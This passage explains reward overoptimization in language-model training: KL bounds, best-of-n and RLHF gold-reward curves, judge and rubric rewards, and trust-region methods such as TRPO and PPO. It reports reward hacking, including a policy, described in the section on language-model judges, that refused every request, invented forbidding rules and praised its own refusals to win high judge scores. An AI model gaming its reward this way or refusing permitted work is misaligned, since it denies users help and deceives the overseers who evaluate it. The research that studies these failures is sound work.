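σ√(2·KL).

Mroueh (2024) proves this inequality for the reward in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, and the same proof works for the error. Without the tail assumption, the inequality can fail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily large average error at an arbitrarily small KL.

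### Why small gains scale with the square root of KL

The policy with the highest expected reward at a given KL from the old policy is a tilted version of the old policy. Tilting multiplies the probability of each response by exp(η·r(y)) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A larger η means a stronger tilt.

When η is small, tilting changes the probability of a response by a factor of about 1 + η(r(y) − r̄), where r̄ is the old average reward. The expected reward therefore rises by about

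Σ_y π(y) · η(r(y) − r̄) · r(y) = η · Var(r).

The log-ratio of the new probability to the old is exactly η·r(y) − log Z, where Z is the rescaling factor and log Z is approximately η·r̄ + η²·Var(r)/2. The new policy's average reward is about r̄ + η·Var(r), so averaging the log-ratio over the new policy gives

KL ≈ η²·Var(r) − η²·Var(r)/2 = η²·Var(r)/2.

The gain is proportional to η and the KL to its square. Eliminating η leaves

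gain ≈ √(2 · Var(r) · KL),

so doubling the gain takes about four times the KL. For the two-response policy with rewards of 1.5 and 0.5, the variance is 0.16. A tilt of η = 0.1 moves A from 20% to 21.6%, for a gain of 0.0165 at a KL of 0.0008 nats. A tilt of η = 1 moves it to 40.5%, for a gain of 0.205 at 0.109 nats, while the square-root rule predicts 0.187 from that KL.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives an exact version for a tilt of any size. The gain equals the sum of the KL divergences between the old and new policies in both directions, divided by η. This follows from subtracting the average of the log-ratio above under the old policy from its average under the new one, which cancels log Z and leaves η times the gain. With η = 1, the two divergences are 0.109 and 0.095, which add up to the gain of 0.205 apart from rounding.

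*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the learned reward rose roughly linearly with √KL during RLHF training. It explains this with an expansion for small policy changes and suggests that most of the training stayed in the range where the expansion holds. The linear trend is weak evidence that it did, because a normally distributed reward would produce the same trend however far the policy moved. Tilting a normal distribution of variance 1 by η raises its mean by exactly η and gives a KL of η²/2, so the mean rises linearly with √KL even when η is large.

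A small tilt changes the true objective by about η·Cov(r, g), where Cov is the covariance under the old policy. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) derives an exact formula for the gain that reduces to this one when the tilt is small. A small tilt therefore helps if the learned reward and the marginal reward are positively correlated on the old policy's responses, and hurts if they are negatively correlated. Fit error reduces the predicted gain by the fraction Cov(r, e)/Var(r), which doesn't depend on η, so smaller steps reduce the relative size of the curvature error but not of the fit error.

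The two limits combine neatly for small moves. Write d for √(2·KL), and let σ_r and σ_e be the standard deviations of the learned reward and its error. Pinsker's inequality says that total variation is at most √(KL/2), or d/2, so if L is measured per unit of total variation, the guaranteed gain is about

(σ_r − σ_e) · d − L·d²/8.

There is no guarantee at any step size if the errors vary more than the learned reward does, and when they vary less, curvature limits the step. For an objective that averages a fixed score, the curvature L is zero, so this formula sets no limit. A limit appears only after a larger move, when the new policy concentrates on responses that the old one rarely gave.

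### A best-of-n example

Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to make such a move without changing the model. The developer samples n answers, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. An answer that outscores a fraction u of the old policy's answers becomes n·u^(n−1) times as likely, since the other n − 1 samples must all score lower. Averaging the square of this ratio over u from 0 to 1 and subtracting 1 gives

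χ² = n²/(2n − 1) − 1,

and the corresponding calculation for KL gives ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Both formulas are exact when answers never tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that for a finite set of answers the KL formula is only an upper bound, and it can be loose when the model often repeats itself. If the model gives answer A 20% of the time and answer B otherwise, best-of-n can at most make A certain, which is a KL divergence of 1.61 nats, but the formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64.

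Suppose the learned scores follow a standard normal distribution, in units of the true score, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The learned score then rises by the expected maximum of n standard normal samples. The fifth column of the table shows this rise minus the largest loss possible under the chi-squared bound, 0.5 · √χ². The last column shows the rise minus 0.5 · √(2·KL), the largest loss possible if the errors have Gaussian-like tails of scale 0.5.

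| n | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Gain in learned score | Guaranteed true gain | Guarantee with Gaussian-like tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.29 | 1.03 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 3.27 | 1.42 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 7.26 | 1.77 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| 32 | 2.50 | 15.3 | 2.07 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 31.3 | 2.34 | none | 1.08 |

Under the chi-squared bound, the guarantee is best at about n = 8 samples and disappears by n = 64, because the learned score grows roughly with the square root of ln n while √χ² grows with the square root of n. With Gaussian-like tails, the guarantee is still rising at n = 64. If no answer is off by more than 0.5, the total-variation bound limits the loss at n = 64 to 0.92 and guarantees a gain of 1.42. So an error of "about 0.5" can give anything from no guarantee to a large one, depending on what the developer knows about the rare errors.

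The chi-squared column is a worst case. The loss would reach the bound at n = 64 only if the errors rose in exact proportion to how much more likely best-of-n makes each answer. The learned score would then be almost right for the bottom 95% of answers, but it would overrate an answer at the 99th percentile, whose true score would be −0.6, by about 3 points. If the errors were normal and independent of the true score, the true gain would be three quarters of the gain in the learned score. It would keep growing with n, from 0.77 at n = 4 to 1.76 at n = 64.

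### Low average error does not ensure a good policy

The worst case requires the learned reward to overrate the responses it scores highest, and a low average error under the old policy doesn't rule this out. Suppose the old policy gives one response once in 10,000 samples, and the learned reward overrates it by 1 point but is right about everything else. The root-mean-square error under the old policy is 0.01. If that response has the highest learned score, a policy that maximizes the score always gives it, and the root-mean-square error rises to 1. A test on 1,000 of the old policy's responses would have less than a 10% chance of including the overrated one.

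Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that no selection method can avoid this problem in general. They measure regret, which is how far the method's true reward falls short of a better policy's. They also define coverage, C, which equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of that better policy from the old one. If a developer knows only that the root-mean-square error under the old policy is ε, then for any method there is a case in which the regret is at least

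¼ · √C · ε.

With an average error of 0.01 and a coverage of 1,600, the regret can be at least 0.1, ten times the average error. This lower bound has the same form as the chi-squared upper bound, so a better proof could tighten the upper bound by at most a constant factor. Any larger improvement requires more information about the errors.

Best-of-n does worse than this limit. Huang and colleagues show that its regret has two parts. One shrinks as n grows, because the samples are more likely to include a good answer. The other can grow as √n · ε, because the samples are also more likely to include a badly overrated answer. Choosing n to balance the two leaves a worst-case regret proportional to ε^(2/3), so cutting the error by a factor of 1,000 improves the guarantee only by a factor of 100. Best-of-n has lower regret if the better policy doesn't make any response much more likely than the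 old policy does, but Huang and colleagues don't expect this to hold in general.

### How loose are the bounds?

The chi-squared bound is of little use when the policy moves far. The chi-squared divergence is always at least exp(KL) − 1, so at a KL of 10 nats its square root is at least 148. The bound then guarantees any gain in the true reward only if the standard deviation of the error is less than 1/148 of the gain in the learned reward.

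A tighter analysis helps mostly with small moves. Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the learned and true rewards have a known correlation ρ under the old policy, and derive a guarantee like the one in the table. Liu and colleagues instead find the worst true reward that is consistent with that correlation. When both rewards have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under the old policy, and the learned reward has risen by G, they guarantee a true gain of at least

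ρ·G − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − G²).

Subtracting G² removes the part of the policy's movement that the rise in the learned reward explains. In the best-of-n example, if the errors are uncorrelated with the true score, ρ is 0.87. The guarantee, in the table's units, then rises from 0.46 to 0.57 at n = 4 but stays at 0.12 at n = 32.

A developer who relies on a guarantee of this kind may also stop training too early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) treats rewards as vectors and assumes that the angle between the learned and true rewards is at most θ. A step can't lower the true reward if its angle with the learned reward is at most 90° − θ. For θ = 30°, training can continue as long as each step raises the learned reward at least half as fast as a step directly along it would.

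They tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees. Without it, the true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented every decline, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it stops training as soon as any reward within the angle could fall, even if nearly all the others would still rise.

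Accuracy on ordinary test data is also more informative than the worst case suggests. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) compared the accuracy of reward models with the results of optimizing against them, using best-of-n and a policy gradient method. More accurate models generally led to better policies. The relationship was weaker when the test prompts differed from those used in the optimization, but the test responses didn't seem to need to come from the policy being optimized.

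## How far have trained models moved before the true reward fell?

In most experiments that track a trusted score during training, the score rises, peaks and then falls while the learned reward keeps rising. How far the policy has moved when the score peaks varies with the reward, the training method and the task, so a limit that worked in one experiment won't reliably work in another.

### The gold-reward curves

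Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements with their gold reward model. Their policies were language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters that could already follow instructions. They optimized these against the proxy rewards using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning with PPO, a policy gradient method that discourages large individual updates. They set the starting policy's average score to zero and the variance of the gold scores to 1.

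Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold reward R followed one curve for each method:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). For reinforcement learning, they tried several forms of curve and kept the one that fitted and extrapolated best.

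The true reward peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, the derivative is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). Substituting these distances into the curves gives the height of each peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
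| d at which the whole gain is lost | α/β | exp(α/β) |

Best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the KL of the peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times.

A small change in β moves the reinforcement-learning peak a long way. With illustrative values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the peak is at a KL of 55 nats, but reducing β by 10% moves it to 106 nats. The same reduction would raise the KL at the best-of-n peak by only 23%. A developer who fits the reinforcement-learning curve to early training could therefore badly misjudge where the peak is.

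In the best-of-n curve, α is the slope near the start, where βd is negligible and the gold reward grows in proportion to d = √KL. For a small tilt towards the proxy, a gold score with variance 1 rises by √2 · ρ · d, where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and gold scores on the starting policy's responses. So α should be roughly √2 · ρ, which is lower when the proxy has more fit error on those responses. The β term reflects the extra fit error that appears as the policy moves towards responses the proxy scores inaccurately. Neither term includes curvature error, because the gold model gives each response a fixed score.

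Gao and colleagues interpret the two terms similarly. They attribute the lost slope to noise and the later decline mostly to responses unlike the proxy's training data. Independent, normally distributed noise could not explain the decline, because with only that noise the gold score would keep rising, as in the earlier best-of-n example.

The slope of the reinforcement-learning curve becomes infinite as d approaches zero, so the curve has no such initial slope. Gao and colleagues say the formula probably doesn't hold near zero. In this curve, α is the gold reward at a KL of 1 nat, where log d is zero.

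### What moved the peak

Policies could be optimized further against larger proxy models before the true reward fell. With reinforcement learning, the same α fit proxies of every size, while β fell as proxy size increased. The early gains in true reward were therefore similar across sizes, but the reward peaked later and higher with larger proxies. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size.

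More comparisons also helped, but Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for their effect. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, but training on 8,000 different ones did.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found a clearer relationship between the amount of training data and the highest gold reward reached. They had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label up to 300,000 pairs of responses, and trained proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters on different amounts of this data. For each proxy, they tried best-of-n up to n = 8,192, or about 8 nats, and recorded the peak gold reward. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation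 in this peak. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish the two, but one based on √M explained only 80.3%.

They derive the √log M rule from a model in which each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward. The gain is then at most

σ · √(2 · min(KL, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. Once the KL exceeds the logarithm, moving further cannot raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons therefore support only about 2.3 more nats. This figure comes from the theory, since Aouad and colleagues measured how high the peak was and not how its position changed. They also did not train any policies, but selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model.

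Policy size mattered less. Gao and colleagues found that their 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one, because it started from a higher gold score, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both. They compared only two sizes, so this is limited evidence.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in runs where the policy and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but the gold reward at any given KL was no better than without a penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Ackermann and colleagues later got better results by periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one than by using a fixed penalty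 or one that weakened on a schedule, so how developers apply the penalty can matter.

### Reward and the square root of KL

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The learned reward rose roughly linearly with √KL, and the lines for different sizes were roughly parallel when the policies shared a reward model. The KL penalty probably had little effect on how far the policies moved. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the KL was typically below 100 nats, so it typically subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. A difference of 0.1 in score corresponds to people preferring the higher-scoring response 52.5% of the time.

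The straight line describes the learned reward, which can keep rising after the true reward has peaked. To check for this, the researchers split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then optimized policies against one model and scored the results with the other. The two models agreed early in training, but the second later gave lower scores than the first. Larger reward models were more robust. The two models may have shared some mistakes, so the gap between their scores could understate the real error.

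Later work supports the square-root relationship mainly for the learned reward and for early gains in the true one. Gao and colleagues also found that proxy scores eventually grew roughly linearly with √KL, but the relationship was not linear near the start, and a straight line fitted the best-of-n results poorly. The gold scores eventually fell. The Anthropic researchers had speculated that the line might be an upper limit on the reward at a given KL. Mroueh later proved a limit of this form, σ√(2·KL), for rewards with Gaussian-like tails.

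### Training without a separate reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and similar methods train the policy directly on comparisons. They treat β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) as the reward, where π is the policy being trained, π_ref is the reference policy, and β is a coefficient. They adjust the policy so that this implicit reward predicts people's choices. A smaller β lets the policy move further from π_ref.

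In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, with seven coefficients for each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones for 256 posts, and the models' win rate served as the gold reward. Win rates again rose with KL and then fell. Runs that allowed the most movement often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

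The smallest model moved furthest and performed worst, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. This differs from Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size made little difference to the peak in true reward. But a model trained with DPO is both the policy and the implicit reward, so changing its size changes both.

The reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL, the best-of-n form, fitted about equally well. The results therefore confirm that there is a peak but don't show which formula is right.

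Rafailov and colleagues trace the decline partly to responses that don't appear in the comparisons. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two comparisons between the first and second, with each preferred once. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy makes these two equally likely. The loss is the same whether the policy gives each of them a probability of 50%, or gives each 1% and the third response 98%, even though the data contain no information about the third response's quality.

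### Language-model judges and rubrics

Similar declines have appeared when a language model supplied the reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on its scores. They trained three policies with 4 billion to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. Every policy trained with a judge that scored answers without reasoning first ended up with a high score from that judge and a poor one from the gold judge. Larger judges delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented the decline.

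When policies were trained against judges that reasoned before scoring, the gold score kept rising, but at least one of these policies had learned to exploit the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. Liu, Yu and colleagues inspected more than 100 of its outputs, and in every one it refused the request, invented a rule that forbade it, and added a note praising the refusal. The gold judge gave these answers high scores. The policy also fooled GPT-4.1 on a separate creative-writing benchmark, where GPT-4.1 preferred it to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A rising gold score is therefore weak evidence of improvement if the policy can find answers that deceive the gold judge too.

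*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied judges for creative writing. It used online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and a judge chooses between them. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed more often with the gold judge on a fixed test set. But policies trained with judges that gave only a verdict reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons.

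Larger policies also peaked earlier. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130, a 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, and two smaller ones near the end of the roughly 460-step run. Raychev and colleagues report these peaks in training steps, so the larger policies may have peaked earlier only because they moved farther per step.

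When Raychev and colleagues weakened the regularization that holds the policy near its reference, the gold rating rose. Their runs showed no general decline at the weaker settings, unlike Rafailov and colleagues' runs on a fixed set of comparisons. However, Raychev and colleagues smoothed the KL measurements, and they say the data don't establish a safe limit. The gold rating also didn't reflect a loss of variety. In one setting with a high rating, 94% of the stories had the same opening line.

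With a rubric reward, a developer writes a list of criteria for each prompt, a judge decides which ones the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they scored the models on separate benchmarks with both that judge and a stronger gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 8-billion-parameter model's gold score on the medical benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The table compares each model's highest gold score with its average over steps 400 to 600.

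| Model size | Medical: peak | Medical: later average | Science: peak | Science: later average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the gold judge couldn't make its score fall while the other score rose. Randomly leaving out some criteria at each step reduced the decline in most cases but did not eliminate it.

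A more accurate judge can keep performance improving until training ends. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with identical settings under two judges. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria, and the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%. With the weaker judge, performance on the HealthBench medical benchmark peaked at step 200, and the model had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, performance was still improving when training ended.

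All three panel members rejected a growing share of the criteria that the weaker training judge had just begun to mark as met, rising from 39% to 65% on medical prompts. Under the stronger judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

A more accurate judge cannot correct a rubric that omits something important. Even with the stronger judge, panel members who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges who assessed the answers without it preferred the original. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training similarly raised the models' coverage score by 5 points, but their score for appropriateness, which the training reward left out, fell by 28 points to less than half its starting value. This happened at both model sizes and in every repeated run.

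### Why one safe KL does not fit every model

KL adds up over tokens, so a fixed total allows less KL per token in a longer answer. A limit of 10 nats per response allows an average of 0.2 nats per token in a 50-token summary, but only 0.005 in a 2,000-token answer. A fixed limit per token would instead allow the longer answer 40 times as much total KL.

How far a policy moves before the gold reward falls also depends on the optimization method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to reach overoptimization. Without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps in reinforcement learning, while in best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher gold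 peak. They conclude that KL shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

Some changes also add a lot of KL but have little effect on quality. Suppose a model begins half its answers with "Sure", and training makes it begin all of them that way. If nothing else changes, the KL is 0.69 nats. If training instead makes a dangerous answer 100 times as common, from one in 10,000 responses to one in 100, the KL is only 0.036 nats. A KL limit loose enough to allow the harmless change would also allow the dangerous one.

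A policy can move a given distance more safely when its reward is more accurate. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason at length, drops the KL penalty because such models may need to move far from where they started. This is safer than it would be in standard RLHF because DAPO's reward depends on whether the final answer matches a known correct one.

A single policy can move too far on some prompts and not far enough on others. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that some early models gave exaggerated responses to mildly sensitive questions, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Scores on harmful requests were at the upper end of the range in the reward model's data, while scores on ordinary requests were still well within that range. The researchers concluded that they had overoptimized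 for harmlessness and probably underoptimized for helpfulness.

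## What does a trust region guarantee?

The experiments above measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point over a whole training run. A trust region instead caps how far the policy may move in each update. If the cap is tight enough, the update cannot lower the expected reward. But the caps required by the proof of this guarantee are thousands of times tighter than the ones developers use. The guarantee also covers only the reward that training optimizes, which in RLHF is the learned reward.

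### The performance difference lemma

The performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002, gives the exact effect of an update on an agent's expected reward, including the effect of visiting different states. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, write it as

J(π') − J(π) = Σ_s ρ_π'(s) · Σ_a π'(a | s) · A_π(s, a).

Here J is the expected discounted total reward, A_π is the advantage under the old policy π, and ρ_π'(s) is the new policy's discounted number of visits to state s. Summed over all states, these visits equal 1/(1 − γ).

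The proof is to sum the discounted advantages along any path that the new policy takes. An action's advantage is the reward it earns, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. In the sum, each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so these values cancel. This leaves the new policy's total reward minus the old policy's value at the start.

A developer can't use the lemma directly, because the samples come from the old policy and show only where the old policy goes. The surrogate objective therefore replaces the new policy's visits with the old policy's:

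S(π') = Σ_s ρ_π(s) · Σ_a π'(a | s) · A_π(s, a).

To estimate it, the developer weights the advantage of each sampled action by the ratio π'(a | s) / π(a | s).

Suppose a delivery robot chooses between a road, which earns 0.5, and a bridge, which earns 1 if the robot gets across and 0 if it falls. The old policy takes the bridge 10% of the time and gets across in 90% of attempts, so its expected reward is 0.54. An update raises the bridge's share to 50% but makes the robot clumsier, so it gets across only 40% of the time. The change in route has an expected advantage of 0.16, and the clumsiness lowers the expected reward by 0.5 on each visit to the bridge. The surrogate weights this loss by the old policy's 10% rate of bridge visits, so it predicts a gain of 0.16 − 0.05 = 0.11. The new policy takes the bridge 50% of the time, so the expected reward changes by 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09.

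With an update a tenth as large, the robot takes the bridge 14% of the time and gets across in 85% of attempts. The surrogate predicts a gain of 0.011, and the real gain is 0.009. The tenfold smaller step cuts the error a hundredfold, from 0.20 to 0.002, because the surrogate matches the expected reward to first order. The error would be the same even if the reward were perfect, because it comes from the change in where the robot goes.

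### The lower bound

Schulman, Levine and colleagues prove that

J(π') − J(π) ≥ S(π') − C · (largest KL divergence in any state), with C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action. One of their proofs imagines running both policies on the same random numbers. If the total variation between the policies is at most α in every state, the two runs can be paired so that they choose different actions at most a fraction α of the time. The surrogate handles the first disagreement correctly, because up to then both runs have visited the same states. It can go wrong only if they disagree again, and the chance of two disagreements is proportional to α². With a discount factor of γ, an episode lasts effectively 1/(1 − γ) steps, and the number of pairs of steps at which the runs could disagree grows with the square of that length.

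For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600. A predicted gain of 0.1 is then certain to be a real gain only if the KL divergence is below about 0.0000025 nats in every state. At that distance, no action's probability can change by more than about 0.1 percentage points. (The paper uses the fact that α² is at most the KL. Pinsker's inequality would halve the constant, which makes little practical difference.)

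A larger predicted gain doesn't help much, because with these values the surrogate can't exceed 200α. The penalty, written in terms of total variation, is 39,600α², so the bound guarantees no improvement once α exceeds 0.5%, whatever the rewards are.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and a radius of 0.01 nats in their experiments, about 4,000 times the limit above. They also capped the average KL over the visited states instead of the largest, because capping it separately in every state was impractical. They say the penalty from the theory would make the steps very small.

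Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, narrowed this gap with a bound that uses the average:

J(π') − J(π) ≥ S(π') − (2γε' / (1 − γ)²) · (average total variation over the old policy's visits).

Here ε' is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected advantage. It is usually smaller than ε, because it averages over the actions in a state. An update that maximizes the surrogate can't have a negative predicted gain, since leaving the policy unchanged is always an option. So if the average KL is at most δ, the loss from one update is at most

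√(2δ) · γε' / (1 − γ)².

This supports the use of an average limit, but the usual radius of 0.01 is justified by experiments, not by the formula. At that radius and γ = 0.99, the formula limits the loss to 1,400ε', while the performance difference lemma alone limits it to ε'/(1 − γ), or 100ε'. The formula gives a tighter limit than the lemma only when δ is below about 0.00005 nats.

Both bounds also assume that the developer knows the advantages exactly, but in practice the developer estimates them with a neural network or from a small sample. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, 2025) points out that guarantees of this kind need accurate values for essentially every state and action, which a network with limited capacity can't provide. The paper derives a version of the lemma that includes the approximation error, and an algorithm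 that maximizes a lower bound based on it. The algorithm did well in small simulations, but it requires value estimates that satisfy an extra set of inequalities.

### How TRPO enforces the limit

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the algorithm in the 2015 paper, repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate each action's advantage from the rewards that follow it.
2. Compute the gradient g of the surrogate, and approximate the average KL by ½ · xᵀFx. Here x is the change in the parameters, and F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to them.
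3. Solve Fx = g. The solution, called the natural gradient, is the direction that raises the surrogate fastest for a given KL. The conjugate gradient method finds it approximately in about ten rounds, without ever storing F.
4. Scale x so that the approximate KL equals the radius δ.
5. Check the actual surrogate and the actual KL, and shorten the step until the surrogate has improved and the KL is within δ.

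In the earlier two-response policy, where A has probability σ(θ) = 0.2, F is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. With δ = 0.01, step 4 increases θ by √(0.02 / 0.16) = 0.354, which raises the probability of A to 0.263. The actual KL is 0.0107, slightly above δ, so step 5, the line search, shortens the move. The line search matters more in large networks. Without it, Schulman, Levine and colleagues occasionally saw steps so large that performance collapsed.

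TRPO trained simulated robots to swim, hop and walk. The natural gradient method, which used a fixed penalty coefficient instead of fixing the KL per update, couldn't make the hopping and walking robots move forward, even with a tuned step size. The researchers could test a limit on the largest KL only on a simple pole-balancing task, where learning was somewhat slower than with a limit on the average KL.

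### Clipping the probability ratio

TRPO is awkward for large networks because of the matrix calculations. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced them with a change to the surrogate that ordinary gradient methods can handle. Let r = π'(a | s) / π(a | s) be the probability ratio of a sampled action, and A its advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

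min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A),

where the clip function moves r to the nearest end of the range if it falls outside, and c is typically 0.2. If an action has a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the action is 20% more likely than before. If the advantage is negative, the objective stops rising once the action is 20% less likely. The minimum keeps the gradient in place when an action has moved the wrong way, so a later step can correct it.

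This removes the incentive to go further, but it doesn't prevent the policy from doing so. In the two-response policy, A has an advantage of 0.8 and B of −0.2. Samples of A stop raising A's probability when it reaches 24%, but samples of B keep lowering B's until it has fallen from 80% to 64%. A is then at 36%, with a ratio of 1.8, and the KL is 0.061 nats, six times the usual TRPO radius. *EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that if every ratio did stay within the range, the KL in every state would be at most c²/2, or 0.02 nats for c = 0.2. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues measured a KL of about 0.02 after their first update on a hopping task, but the objective doesn't guarantee that it stays that small.

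In a network, a step that makes one action more likely also changes the probabilities of many others, including some whose ratios are already outside the range. If those ratios have moved in the favoured direction, their gradient is zero, so the objective does not correct them. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that a policy can step arbitrarily far outside the region and be unable to return.

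Clipping nevertheless worked well in the original experiments. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues compared several limits on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1.

| Limit on each update | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.39 |
| Clipping, c = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping, c = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping, c = 0.3 | 0.70 |
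| KL penalty, best fixed coefficient | 0.72 |
| KL penalty adjusted to reach a target, best target | 0.74 |

Having a limit mattered far more than which kind it was, although the negative score without a limit was due to one task. Clipping at 0.3 did slightly worse than the best KL penalties, so the advantage of clipping depends on choosing c well.

### Language models and long responses

For a language model, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. There is usually no discounting, so the factor 1/(1 − γ)² in the TRPO bound is infinite. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a version in which the number of tokens T takes its place. The surrogate's error is at most

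2ξ · T(T − 1) · α²,

where ξ is the largest absolute reward and α the largest total variation at any token.

This bound grows quickly with response length. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, calculate that it allows an error of 1,677 for a response of 4,096 tokens with a KL of at most 0.0001 nats at each token, although the reward never exceeds 1. They prove a tighter bound, which grows with T^1.5, where T is the response length, and reduces the error to 35. Also using the divergence between whole responses reduces it to 8.2, or to 4.1 if the developer knows the total variation as well. All of these errors still exceed the largest possible reward. Under the T^1.5 bound, a predicted gain of 0.1 is guaranteed to be real only if the KL at every token is below about 0.0000003 nats.

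Qi and colleagues also give a bound that uses the average divergence instead of the largest. Its penalty is 4ξ times the sum of the tokens' average total variations. The surrogate's predicted gain is at most 2ξ times the same sum, so the bound can limit a loss but never guarantee a gain.

Even without a useful guarantee, language-model training needs some limit, because the policy being trained is rarely the one that generated the responses. Developers reuse a batch of responses for several updates, and they often generate the next batch while the policy is still changing. The software that generates text also rounds numbers differently from the software that trains the model, so the two can assign different probabilities to the same response even with identical parameters. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks called experts, are especially sensitive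 to these differences. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a single update changed about 10% of the experts that a 30-billion-parameter model used for the same response.

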